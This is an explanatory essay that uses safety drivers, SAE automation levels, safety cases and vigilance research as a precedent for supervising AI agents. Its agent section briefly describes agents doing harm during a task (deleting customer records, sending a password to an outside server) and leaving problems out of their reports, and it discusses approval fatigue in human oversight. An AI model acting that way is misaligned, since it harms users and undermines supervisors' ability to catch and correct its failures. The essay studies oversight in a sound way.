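# Safety drivers and supervisory control in automated driving as a precedent for AI agents

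## Safety drivers, driving automation and supervised AI agents

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in a test vehicle, watches an automated driving system and takes over when it fails. US crash investigators call this person the vehicle operator. Developers use safety drivers so that they can test their systems on public roads before those systems are good enough to run unattended. Car owners do something similar when they switch on a feature that steers and controls speed but still requires them to watch the road. More recently, people have begun to supervise desk work done by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps.

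With safety drivers, driving automation and supervised AI agents, a person watches a machine act, and whoever deployed the machine relies on that person to catch its failures. Pilots and power plant operators worked this way long before self-steering cars were sold. Driving brought the arrangement to public streets and to people with no special training, and government investigators have since investigated the resulting crashes, most famously after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. That record makes driving a natural precedent for AI agents. It is less clear how good a precedent it is, because a car moving at 40 miles an hour and a program editing files have little in common apart from the person's role.

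### Supervisory control

Engineers call this division of work supervisory control. The idea grew out of remote manipulation. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied how a person could operate a distant mechanical arm, for instance in space, where the signal delay makes guiding every movement by hand slow and clumsy. In a 1967 paper, they proposed giving the distant machine enough sensing and computing power to finish small pieces of work by itself, while the person set goals and checked progress. This helped even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping grip faster than a distant operator can.

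Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict definition of supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting on them and sensing the result without waiting for the person. The term comes from the workplace, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff are, the less the supervisor has to get involved.

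Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better next time. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. The most complex are nuclear plants and modern aircraft. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had already examined underwater vehicles with manipulator arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything at once, so they wanted the machine to alert the person to conditions that might need attention.

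Supervising a car involves only part of this cycle. The driver picks a destination and switches the system on, and then nearly all the work is monitoring and intervening, sometimes with only seconds to spare. With an AI agent, planning and instructing take up much more of the person's effort, and one person may run several agents at once. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) includes a similar arrangement in its six stages of development, which begin with a person doing the work by hand and end with one person supervising several machines.

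In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who typically watches for faults and takes over when one appears. Automation also removes the everyday practice that kept the operator good at the job. The operator must now check a machine that the company installed because it outperformed the operator. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

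### Levels of driving automation

The usual terms for who does what in a car come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Three working arrangements matter here, and they do not correspond exactly to these levels.

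The first is Level 2, or partial automation. The system steers and controls speed together, on a sustained basis, and the driver does everything else: looking out for objects and events, responding to them, and supervising the system at all times. SAE International uses "supervise" to cover both noticing that the system has done something inappropriate and doing something about it. Nor does the system owe the driver a warning. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, stresses that the driver has to notice the problem unprompted and jump in before there is a crash, which is a good deal less help than Sheridan and Hennessy had in mind. (Automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is imminent, does not count as driving automation at all. It acts for a moment and leaves the driver's role as it was.)

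An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, in most designs only within set conditions, such as certain streets, certain weather or speeds below some limit. The term covers Levels 3 to 5, and only Level 5 is free of such limits. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must handle its own failures, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping, and the people in the car are passengers. This is how the finished system is meant to work, but while a developer is still testing it on public roads, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and supervises.

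In driverless operation, nobody in the car helps drive it. Remote staff may still advise a car that gets stuck, for example by telling it that the object in its lane is an empty bag.

A Level 2 car and a Level 4 test car can look identical from outside, since each has someone in the driver's seat watching the automation, ready to take the wheel. SAE International says the test car is still Level 4, because a level reflects the manufacturer's design intent and no set of tests can conclusively establish the level. Koopman finds this troubling in practice because many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 upward. A company can therefore avoid them by declaring that a human supervisor is responsible for safety, which it says makes the car Level 2.

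The roles are also defined by what a person is meant to do, whether or not they do it. A driver who ignores the road while the automation is on still has the role of driver, and someone who has fallen asleep at Level 3 is still officially the user who stands ready to take over. This is sensible for a classification system, since otherwise a car's level would change whenever its driver's attention lapsed. But it means that a level specifies who has the duty to watch without showing whether anyone is watching.

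### Safety drivers and Level 2 owners

The person in the test car has the same basic task as the person in the privately owned car, but very different preparation.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, published recommendations for choosing and training safety drivers, whom it calls in-vehicle fallback test drivers. Candidates should have held a license for at least three years, have no serious moving violations in the last three years, and pass a drug test, a background check and a driving assessment. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology but not naive about it, because safety drivers should expect failure.

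Candidates start in a classroom and on a closed course, where they practice evasive maneuvers in ordinary manual driving. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before they study the automated system itself, including its sensors, each sensor's weaknesses, and how to tell whether the system is engaged. This prepares them to anticipate an error and take control before the situation becomes dangerous. AVSC also recommends periodic re-evaluation. Since July 2026, SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) has provided a formal credential, with an examination for test drivers.

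These are voluntary recommendations, and a company can hire safety drivers without meeting them. They do show what the industry thinks the job demands.

None of this applies to someone who buys a car with a Level 2 feature. AVSC excludes Levels 1 and 2 from its recommendations, and so does SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). Owners need only an ordinary driver's license, and nobody interviews them about their attitude to machine failure. The only instruction they get may be whatever comes with the purchase. After that, Koopman observes, they form their expectations from how the feature behaves day to day.

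Safety drivers and owners also have different purposes. A safety driver's sole responsibility, in the consortium's words, is the safe operation of the vehicle under test. An owner is trying to get somewhere and has to supervise the car on the way, using a feature that appeals largely because it makes the trip less work. However, the owner has a finished product, while the safety driver has a prototype, which can be expected to fail more often. It therefore isn't obvious from the job descriptions alone which of them has the harder task, though the safety driver is clearly the one who has had help.

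### Three ways to supervise an agent

AI agents put their users in a position similar to a safety driver's. A chatbot gives one answer to one question, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that an agent uses a language model to carry out many steps without a person programming or directing each one.

A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice. The agent searches the code, opens the files that look relevant, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. This might take minutes or hours. The programmer can supervise the agent in three ways.

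One method is to approve individual actions. The agent stops before a step, such as a command that deletes a folder, and the programmer reads the command and allows or refuses it. The great advantage of this method is that the programmer can refuse a step before it does any damage. The drawback is frequent interruptions, most of them about harmless steps, and users can develop approval fatigue, in which they approve requests without examining them.

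Another way to supervise the agent is to watch it run. The agent works without stopping while the programmer follows its written reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear, ready to halt it. This is the closest method to the safety driver's job. Mitchell and colleagues accept that watching in real time can help catch mistakes early, but they warn that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. This problem has no exact counterpart in driving, because human drivers can more or less keep up with the road ahead.

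The programmer can also wait until the agent finishes, then read the changed code and the test results before letting any of it into the live shop. This gives a careful reviewer time to find a wrong calculation in the billing code, for example, and discard the change. But a review at the end cannot prevent harm the agent does while working, such as deleting customer records or sending a password to an outside server. The agent may also leave problems out of its report. For reasons like these, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs cannot be the only check.

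Programmers can combine the three by approving risky commands, checking the run occasionally and reading the result at the end. In every version, the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the bug fixed and has other things to do. Mitchell and colleagues emphasize this double role. It makes the typical agent user more like the Level 2 owner than the safety driver. The comparison slightly understates programmers' expertise, since they know code and few car owners know much about radar. But writing software is a different skill from catching one bad command in a long series of good ones.

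### Safety arguments and the human-backup premise

Anyone who puts a machine like this to work should be able to explain why the risk is acceptable. A safety argument is a reasoned explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers call the argument together with its evidence a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must show soundly and clearly that the system is safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. An argument about a test car on dry suburban streets by day therefore does not cover the same car on a wet highway at night.

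The method is now spreading to AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adopts the same definition and suggests that developers of the most advanced models build safety cases suited to their own circumstances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explicitly links these models to older engineering by treating them as safety-critical systems in some of their uses, by the usual test that a failure could kill people or significantly damage property.

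A simple safety argument for a road test might have three premises: the car sometimes fails to recognize a pedestrian, a trained driver sits behind the wheel, and the driver will see the pedestrian and brake in time. The conclusion is that the test is acceptably safe. The company can document the first two premises from its own records. The third is the human-backup premise, the assumption that a person will notice and correct the machine's failures in time. If the machine is not yet safe by itself, the conclusion depends on this premise. An argument for a coding agent has the same structure if its premises are that the agent sometimes proposes a destructive command, every command waits for approval, and the user will spot the bad one.

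The premise holds only if the person is paying attention, recognizes that something is wrong, chooses the right response, and carries it out in time. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) therefore ask that a safety case for road testing show both that the supervisor is alert and able to respond promptly and that the supervisor handles the failures adequately. These are factual claims about how people behave, and they need evidence like any other part of the argument. Making someone responsible for braking, through a job description or a dashboard warning, does not show that they will brake.

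## How an attentive human enters the safety argument

The human-backup premise combines several claims, and a company may have good evidence for some of them and none at all for the others.

### The chain of premises

Suppose a test car is approaching a stop sign behind a low branch, and the software has not registered the sign. A company that relies on its safety driver argues roughly as follows:

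1. The machine will sometimes fail, as it is failing now.
2. A person is watching the road at that moment.
3. The person notices that something is wrong.
4. The person understands the situation and decides what to do.
5. The person acts before anyone comes to harm.
6. The risk from the car and driver together is therefore acceptable.

Uber relied on this chain in Tempe, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

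The company usually knows most about the machine, since it has logs and simulations of past failures. But a driver's attention only helps with failures that a person can correct. Koopman distinguishes limitations, which a driver can learn and plan around, from misbehaviors such as a sudden swerve. For example, if a car never tries to detect traffic lights, its driver soon learns to watch for red ones. A tendency to swerve faster than the driver can steer back is a design defect, which even an attentive driver can't make up for.

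To show that the driver was watching, the company needs a record of where the driver looked, for example from a camera facing the seat. A shift schedule only shows that someone was in the car.

A driver who is watching may still not notice that the car is failing. Until quite late, a car that is about to run a stop sign looks exactly like one that is about to brake for it. The driver has to know where this car normally starts to slow down and realize that it has passed that point. Software that has missed the sign can't be expected to warn the driver. The driver must then work out whether the car is failing or just braking late. Safety drivers have some reason to wait, because taking over early ends the test of how the car would have coped.

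Whether the driver can act in time depends on speed and distance as well as skill. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 59 feet every second, so a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels nearly 120 feet before the brakes begin to work. Koopman puts the response time at a fraction of a second in the best case, but says it can easily reach tens of seconds when a complex situation requires thought.

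The takeover controls also have to work. In a talk three weeks after the Tempe crash, *Ensuring The Safety of On-Road Self-Driving Car Testing* (2018), Koopman asked testers to show that switching off the automation works when things go wrong. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman recommended that the takeover controls meet ISO 26262, the usual safety standard for vehicle electronics, even while the rest of the test car is unfinished.

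Evidence for one of these premises does little to support the others. For example, a driver who brakes well on a closed course may still look at their phone when driving on public roads.

### The harm rate

Koopman and Osyk treat the driver and the car as one combined system, whose failures depend on both. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

harm rate = rate of situations needing intervention × miss probability

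The miss probability is the chance that the supervisor fails to prevent harm when the machine needs correcting. The formula leaves out some crashes, such as those a driver causes by grabbing the wheel when the car is driving safely.

The supervisor succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the miss probability breaks down like this:

miss probability = 1 − (chance of watching × chance of noticing if watching × chance of understanding if noticed × chance of acting in time if understood)

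Here "understanding" includes choosing the right response. If each of the four steps succeeds 99% of the time, the person still misses almost 4% of the failures. Reducing that to 1% requires each step to succeed about 99.75% of the time. If the driver is watching in only 90% of the situations that need intervention, the miss probability is at least 10%, even if the other three steps never fail.

In this invented example, a test car needs 100 interventions per million miles, and its driver misses 1% of them. For simplicity, every miss leads to a crash, though in reality many misses harm nobody because the intersection is empty. The developer then improves the car so that it needs only 10 interventions per million miles.

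| Machine | Interventions needed per million miles | Miss probability | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Improved, driver as good as before | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Improved, driver misses more | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Improved, driver misses far more | 10 | 30% | 3 |

A machine that is ten times better makes the road safer only if the driver's miss probability rises less than tenfold, from 1% to below 10%. At 10%, the crash rate during the test is the same as before. At 30%, it is three times as high as before, and thirty times what the company would predict if it carried over the old 1% figure. The driver is still useful even then, since the improved machine would crash 10 times per million miles with nobody watching, instead of 3.

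The formula gives a rate, but whether that rate is acceptable depends heavily on what it is compared with. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses this for FSD (Supervised), Tesla's most capable Level 2 feature. According to industry figures, the supervised system is about 7 times safer than the average driver. But the average driver's record includes many older cars with no safety technology, and adjusting for this reduces the advantage to 1.7 times. Both figures measure the car and its supervisor together, so they don't show how safe the car would be alone.

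### Why the two factors are not independent

For several reasons, it is a mistake to measure the miss probability once, treat it as a fixed property of the driver, and multiply it by the latest software's failure rate.

The best-known problem is that people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails, as decades of experiments have found. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car that stops at only half of stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If the car has stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it fails to stop at the thousandth. Drivers may also respond more clumsily because they lack practice, a problem Bainbridge described.

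The miss probability can rise even if the driver does not change. Suppose that, of the original car's 100 needed interventions, 90 are easy and the driver catches every one. The other 10 are hard and the driver misses one, so the miss probability is 1%. The engineers then fix the 90 easy failures first because they are common and well understood. The driver still misses one of the remaining 10, so the miss probability rises to 10%. A company that looked only at the number of interventions would see a tenfold improvement, even though the crash rate is unchanged.

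The driver and the car can also fail for the same reason. Low sun can blind a driver and a camera at the same moment, and both have trouble seeing a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. The driver is then more likely than usual to miss the danger, just when the car is most likely to need help. Using the driver's average miss rate from ordinary driving will therefore make the combined system look safer than it is.

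Koopman and Osyk describe how supervision changes as an automated car matures. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds should not be on public roads. When failures are moderately frequent, the driver expects another one soon and tends to stay alert, so the main dangers are a wrong response and eventual fatigue. As failures become infrequent, the driver's attention drifts while the car is still failing often enough to be dangerous. They call this the valley of degraded supervision. When failures become very rare, even a fairly disengaged driver may be enough, especially if the car can detect its own problems and warn the driver well in advance. If the car is believed to essentially never fail, the driver is there only in case that belief is wrong.

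Koopman and Osyk's curves illustrating this are hypothetical, so they don't show how deep the valley is or at what failure rate a given car enters it. Their practical advice doesn't depend on those numbers. Companies will be inclined to relax supervision as the machine improves, but Koopman and Osyk argue that they should tighten it as the technology moves from immature to moderately mature. In its industry guidance, AVSC similarly warns that test drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as errors become rarer, so monitoring them may become more important.

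### Data on the driver

Koopman and Osyk want the company to prove both that its driver is alert and handles failures adequately, and that the machine's failures are compatible with effective human supervision. The company must therefore consider what kinds of failures occur, how often they occur, and whether its drivers can cope with that mix. A lower failure rate is not automatically better. The company must also revisit the safety argument as the software changes, because the earlier evidence describes how drivers supervised an earlier version.

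Data on the driver's attention are the easiest to collect. AVSC recommends that companies monitor and record the driver's state, with real-time warnings for lapses such as eyes off the road. Where the system gives no warnings, someone should periodically review the recordings. The monitoring equipment should be mature technology, so that the company is not testing it at the same time as the automated driving system.

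Data on responses are harder to get. AVSC recommends fault-injection training, in which instructors put the automation into situations it cannot handle and the trainee has to take over. This can show whether a driver understands a failure and reacts in time. But AVSC says fault-injection evaluations should never take place on public roads, so the cleanest measurements come from closed courses and simulators. Drivers there have good reason to expect trouble, so the measured miss probability is probably lower than it would be for the same drivers two hours into an uneventful shift.

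On public roads, the company has to learn from failures that happen on their own. Developers commonly count disengagements, the times when the automation switches off or the driver takes over. AVSC avoids the term because people also use it when the driver switches the system off for a rest break. Even a count that leaves out such breaks mostly records the failures the driver caught. If the car runs a stop sign at an empty intersection and the driver does nothing, the miss isn't counted unless someone finds it in the recordings.

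Counting disengagements can also change how drivers behave. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman points out that drivers may hesitate to take over in uncertain situations if their company treats few disengagements as a sign of progress. The number of disengagements would then fall even as the test became more dangerous.

The driver team's reliability also becomes harder to measure as the car fails less often. Even if the team handles every failure correctly, it takes about 300 failures to be 95% confident that the probability of a miss is below 1%. The original car in the example would produce 300 failures in 3 million miles. The improved car would need 30 million miles, and its software would almost certainly change along the way, making the earlier evidence out of date.

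Measurement is still useful. A company can find out quite quickly that its drivers look away too often or brake too late, and act on that long before it could establish a miss probability of 1%.

### What UL 4600 and SAE J3018 require

Two standards seem relevant to such an argument. One is UL 4600, which sets out how to build and evaluate a safety argument for an autonomous vehicle. The current, third edition, published in 2023 by the safety standards organization UL, assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. UL explicitly excludes road tests of prototypes to the extent that the safety argument relies on a person driving or supervising.

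UL illustrates the boundary with a car designed to warn its driver 10 seconds before handing over control. The standard covers whether the car gives the full 10 seconds and whether a defect stops the brake pedal from working, but not whether 10 seconds is long enough for the driver. Under UL's conditions, a safety case may take credit for training and licensing only to the extent that the qualification gives objective evidence of a person's abilities. The new certificate for test drivers would have to meet the same condition, and a driver's skill on the day of the exam is weak evidence of attention during a monotonous drive months later.

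The standard also does not set an acceptable level of risk. When the first edition came out, its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, said that the edition contained no pass/fail criteria for safety.

SAE J3018, the guidance for road-testing prototypes, does address the safety driver. The current version, SAE International's *J3018 202012* (2020), incorporated AVSC's material on test drivers and changed the document from an information report to a recommended practice. Its subjects include driver training, workload, route choice, pre-trip checks, driver monitoring and debriefing. It also recommends that novices work alongside experienced testers, and that qualified staff evaluate any change to the software's settings during a test before anyone makes it.

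J3018 assumes that the developer has followed a recognized process for finding and reducing hazards in the vehicle, and has checked that added equipment does not interfere with the original car. It does not cover collecting and retaining data on test drivers' performance, which SAE International leaves to users because of the legal questions. Koopman recommends J3018 as an excellent starting point but finds it a bit light on measuring whether the safety driver actually reduces risk. Koopman reads it as implicitly assuming that good training will make tests acceptably safe.

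A company could apparently follow both UL 4600 and J3018 and still have no estimate of its drivers' miss probability. UL 4600 requires a rigorous argument but excludes the supervisor, and J3018 describes how to prepare the supervisor without requiring proof that the preparation worked. Koopman and Osyk's safety case addresses this gap, but companies don't have to follow it because it is only a proposal in a paper.

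### The case for relying on a safety driver

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for putting safety drivers in test cars. Developers cannot find every failure in simulation or on a closed track. In *Mcity ABC Test*, Peng (2019) proposes testing automated vehicles on a track before they enter traffic, but accepts that they must at some point face public roads, particularly while most of the traffic around them still has human drivers. Prototypes will make mistakes there, and Koopman argues that forbidding road tests of imperfect systems would amount to forbidding road tests at this stage. Since the tests will happen, it is better to have a trained person in the car ready to brake. Most jurisdictions that regulate these tests require at least one human supervisor, according to *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), an interview study of safety drivers.

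People can also supervise some kinds of automation well. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay defending the practice, gives the example of ordinary cruise control, where the driver only supervises the car's speed. Drivers stay alert because they have to adjust it every few miles, and it is rare to hear of one who failed to brake for slowing traffic. This fits Koopman and Osyk's account of moderately frequent failures. The example is less reassuring about a mature test car, which may go a whole shift without needing help. Drivers using cruise control also still have to steer, which gives them another reason to watch the road.

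The premise of an attentive driver is most convincing when the company treats supervision as a component that can fail. Such a company would choose and train its drivers carefully, monitor their attention, test their responses, and stop or redesign the trials if the results were poor. It could also add a backup for when the driver fails to act, such as automatic emergency braking. The driver would then be a real safeguard with a known failure rate, like a brake or a sensor.

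Koopman proposes that testing should be no more dangerous to pedestrians than ordinary traffic, because they have not agreed to take part. US cars travel roughly 500 million miles for each pedestrian they kill. Test fleets at the time of the Tempe crash had driven far less than that, so a fleet as safe as ordinary traffic would probably have killed no pedestrians. A fleet several times more dangerous could easily have killed none either, so a record without deaths proved very little. Data on how the safety drivers performed could reveal the danger much sooner.

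## Why attention declines when people monitor automation

A company that measures how well its safety drivers catch failures may find that they miss too many. It needs to know why before it can do much about it. "The driver wasn't paying attention" is too broad to explain the misses, because it can describe at least four problems with different causes. A test that reveals one of these problems can miss the others.

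### Four problems with one name

Imagine four drivers in identical cars, each approaching a stalled truck that the automation has failed to detect. All four brake too late.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare events as time spent watching for them grows. It can affect a driver who has watched the road for 50 minutes. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of a machine, typically because it seldom fails. A driver who has seen the car brake correctly for weeks may check the road less often. Loss of situation awareness tends to affect people who are "out of the loop" because the machine has been making all the decisions. A driver may look up in time but have lost track of the surrounding traffic, and need several seconds to work out whether the next lane is free. Deliberate distraction is choosing to do something else, such as watching a video on a phone.

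| Problem | What it predicts | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Misses rise with time on watch and fall after a break | Present hazards throughout a long drive and compare early and late detection |
| Automation complacency | Misses depend on how the machine has behaved so far | Vary the machine's reliability and count how often people check it |
| Loss of situation awareness | People respond slowly or wrongly even after they look up | Pause a simulation and ask what is nearby, or time the recovery after a takeover |
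| Deliberate distraction | Misses occur during other activities, even in the first minute | Record eyes, hands and phone use |

These problems overlap on the road. As a three-hour shift goes on, the driver has been watching for longer and has also seen the car succeed more often, so either could explain a rise in misses. A break helps separate the two, because half an hour off should undo a vigilance decrement but gives the driver no new reason to distrust the car. Distraction is easier to establish because a camera can record it, but the recording doesn't show why the driver picked up the phone. This is one reason it is hard to say whether the operator in the Tempe crash had a vigilance decrement.

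### Mackworth's clock test

Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War, when British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German U-boats. The observers had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed, according to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

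Mackworth published the results of his clock experiment in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes the apparatus as a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. About once every two minutes it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. Some people watched for an hour, others watched for two, and another group did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

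Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. The people who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried other ways of keeping people alert. Some participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Only one call came, after an hour, urging them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply, although waiting for the phone had made it worse overall. Mackworth told others to expect more skips while an aircraft on a second display was in a danger zone, but this had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, treats the phone call as a helpful interruption. It also reports that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing, so a company that only tells its safety drivers to concentrate is using a method that failed in 1948.

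According to the National Academies, later experiments showed that the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15 minutes. A safety driver on a two-hour shift would therefore spend most of it at the lower level of attention, and a 15-minute driving test would mostly measure the better performance at the start.

The decline may be smaller on the road than in Mackworth's test, though. A stalled truck is much easier to see than a skip of a small pointer, and people's ability to detect a signal declines less over time when the signal is strong.

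### What gets worse during a long watch

A driver who responds to fewer signs of trouble may be seeing them less well, or may see them as clearly as ever but wait for stronger evidence before braking. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities by counting false alarms (reports of a target that isn't there) as well as missed targets.

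The theory assumes that ordinary events and real targets both produce varying amounts of evidence, with targets producing more on average. A person reports a target when the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It can be worked out from the share of targets the person reports (the hit rate) and the share of ordinary events that the person mistakes for targets (the false alarm rate):

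d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose an observer starts by catching 84% of targets and raising a false alarm on 16% of ordinary events. These convert to about +1 and −1, so d′ is 2. An hour later, the observer catches 69% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of ordinary events. These convert to about +0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still 2. The observer can tell targets from ordinary events as well as before, but now needs half a standard deviation more evidence before reporting a target.

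People have a sensible reason to raise the threshold. They may expect too many targets at first, then adjust as they learn how rare targets are. *The vigilance decrement* describes the psychologist Angus Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, which strongly supported this explanation. A driver whose car hardly ever fails would likewise learn to expect few failures. Hesitating is then reasonable given how rare failures are, but it is still a poor choice because a missed failure can do far more harm than an unnecessary touch of the brakes.

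Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity declines as well. In many experiments, people raise hardly any false alarms. If false alarms can't fall further, a higher threshold reduces only the hits, and the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that didn't happen. Lapses can also mislead, because someone who drifts off for a few seconds responds to nothing, which can look like a mixture of a higher threshold and weaker perception even though it is neither.

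In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tried to distinguish between lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses by comparing how people responded to signals of different strengths early and late in a task. They found evidence of all three. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to data from another large study, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some reported losses of sensitivity may be artifacts, but considers it unwarranted to rule out real losses in every situation.

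The distinction matters for training. According to the National Academies, people who practice with frequent targets detect more of them, even after targets become rare. This gives some support to the fault-injection training that AVSC recommends. Such training may well make a driver quicker to suspect the car, but it is less clear that it would help a driver whose attention lapses for three seconds just as the truck appears.

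### Depleted attention or too little to do

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, ran a vigilance experiment in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself for 40 minutes while 22 participants watched for hazards on the road. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. Their reactions also slowed, and they described the work as demanding and distressing.

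This decline has two main explanations. The first is depletion, which means that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. The second is underload, which means that the person has so little to do that their attention drifts. Both fit Mackworth's finding that a break restores performance, but they suggest opposite remedies. The driver should have less to monitor if the problem is depletion, or more to do if it is underload.

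The same team tested the two accounts in a follow-up with 60 participants. The simulated car traveled through fog at 60 miles an hour. Every two or four seconds, it passed a car stopped at an intersection, which was visible for about a third of a second. Roughly one in 19 of the stopped cars stuck out 15 inches into the participant's lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one that did. The stopped cars alternated between left and right for half the participants and appeared on a random side for the rest.

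Boredom doesn't seem to be the main problem, since making the task busier didn't keep people more alert. Participants detected fewer hazards when cars appeared more often and when they couldn't predict which side to watch. Between the first and last ten minutes, detection fell by 20% in the most demanding version and 6% in the least demanding.

The team concluded that the drivers were overloaded, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. People do worse at harder tasks whether or not they are depleted, so the relevant comparison is how steeply performance fell, and those differences were not statistically significant. The team also found a loss of sensitivity, which would fit depletion, but it used a measure called A′. Simulations described in *The vigilance decrement* show that A′ can fall when only the threshold has changed, and the drivers' threshold did rise during the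 drive.

*Underload on the Road* (2021) favors the underload account. It reviews 20 papers on partially automated driving, which it defines more broadly than usual as Levels 1 to 3. Part of its evidence is that drivers often rate their workload as lower after automated driving than after manual driving. The exhaustion of the drivers in the fog doesn't necessarily contradict this. The follow-up compared their ratings with the midpoint of the scale, not with manual driving, so watching a car drive itself could be tiring and still be less work than driving it.

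Underload might harm attention through passive fatigue and mind-wandering. In passive fatigue, staying focused on an undemanding task gradually wears a person out. This is a kind of depletion, so the underload and depletion explanations overlap. In mind-wandering, the person's attention shifts from the task to their own thoughts. Drivers in a study by Körber and colleagues reported more mind-wandering near the end of a simulated drive of about 42 minutes than near the beginning.

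Passive fatigue and mind-wandering are difficult to tell apart, because either could cause slower responses, longer blinks and lower engagement scores. Heart rate may help distinguish them. Other research links mind-wandering to a higher heart rate, while several studies of automated driving found a lower one, which points toward passive fatigue. *Underload on the Road* treats this as tentative evidence that needs replication. Of the 20 papers it reviews, 11 mention passive fatigue, mind-wandering or both as a possible cause, with little consensus among them.

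There may be no single answer to find. *The vigilance decrement* expects several explanations to hold at once, to different degrees in different tasks. That seems plausible for driving, because inspecting a car in the fog every two seconds is very unlike sitting on an empty freeway. The same person could find one exhausting and the other dull. (Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets as time passes, and caffeine reduces the decline, which should make anyone wary of explaining the whole effect by daydreams.)

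### Complacency and the dispute over the word

Those experiments mainly examined time on task. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) instead varied the reliability of the automation. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

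For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than those with the changing one.

The comparison was between constant and changing reliability, so it doesn't prove that a reliable machine makes people complacent. Some people in the constant group worked with a routine that was consistently poor. This evidence suggests that people can stop checking a machine even when it isn't excellent, perhaps just because it has behaved the same way for a while.

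When participants had only the systems to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Participants with other tasks therefore seem to have given more of their attention to the ones that plainly needed them. A safety driver who also has to log events on a tablet is in a similar position. One with no other duties should do better, although Mackworth's participants also had just one thing to watch and still got worse.

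Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it blames the person. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the word only renames the failure. An investigator says the operator missed a fault because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault.

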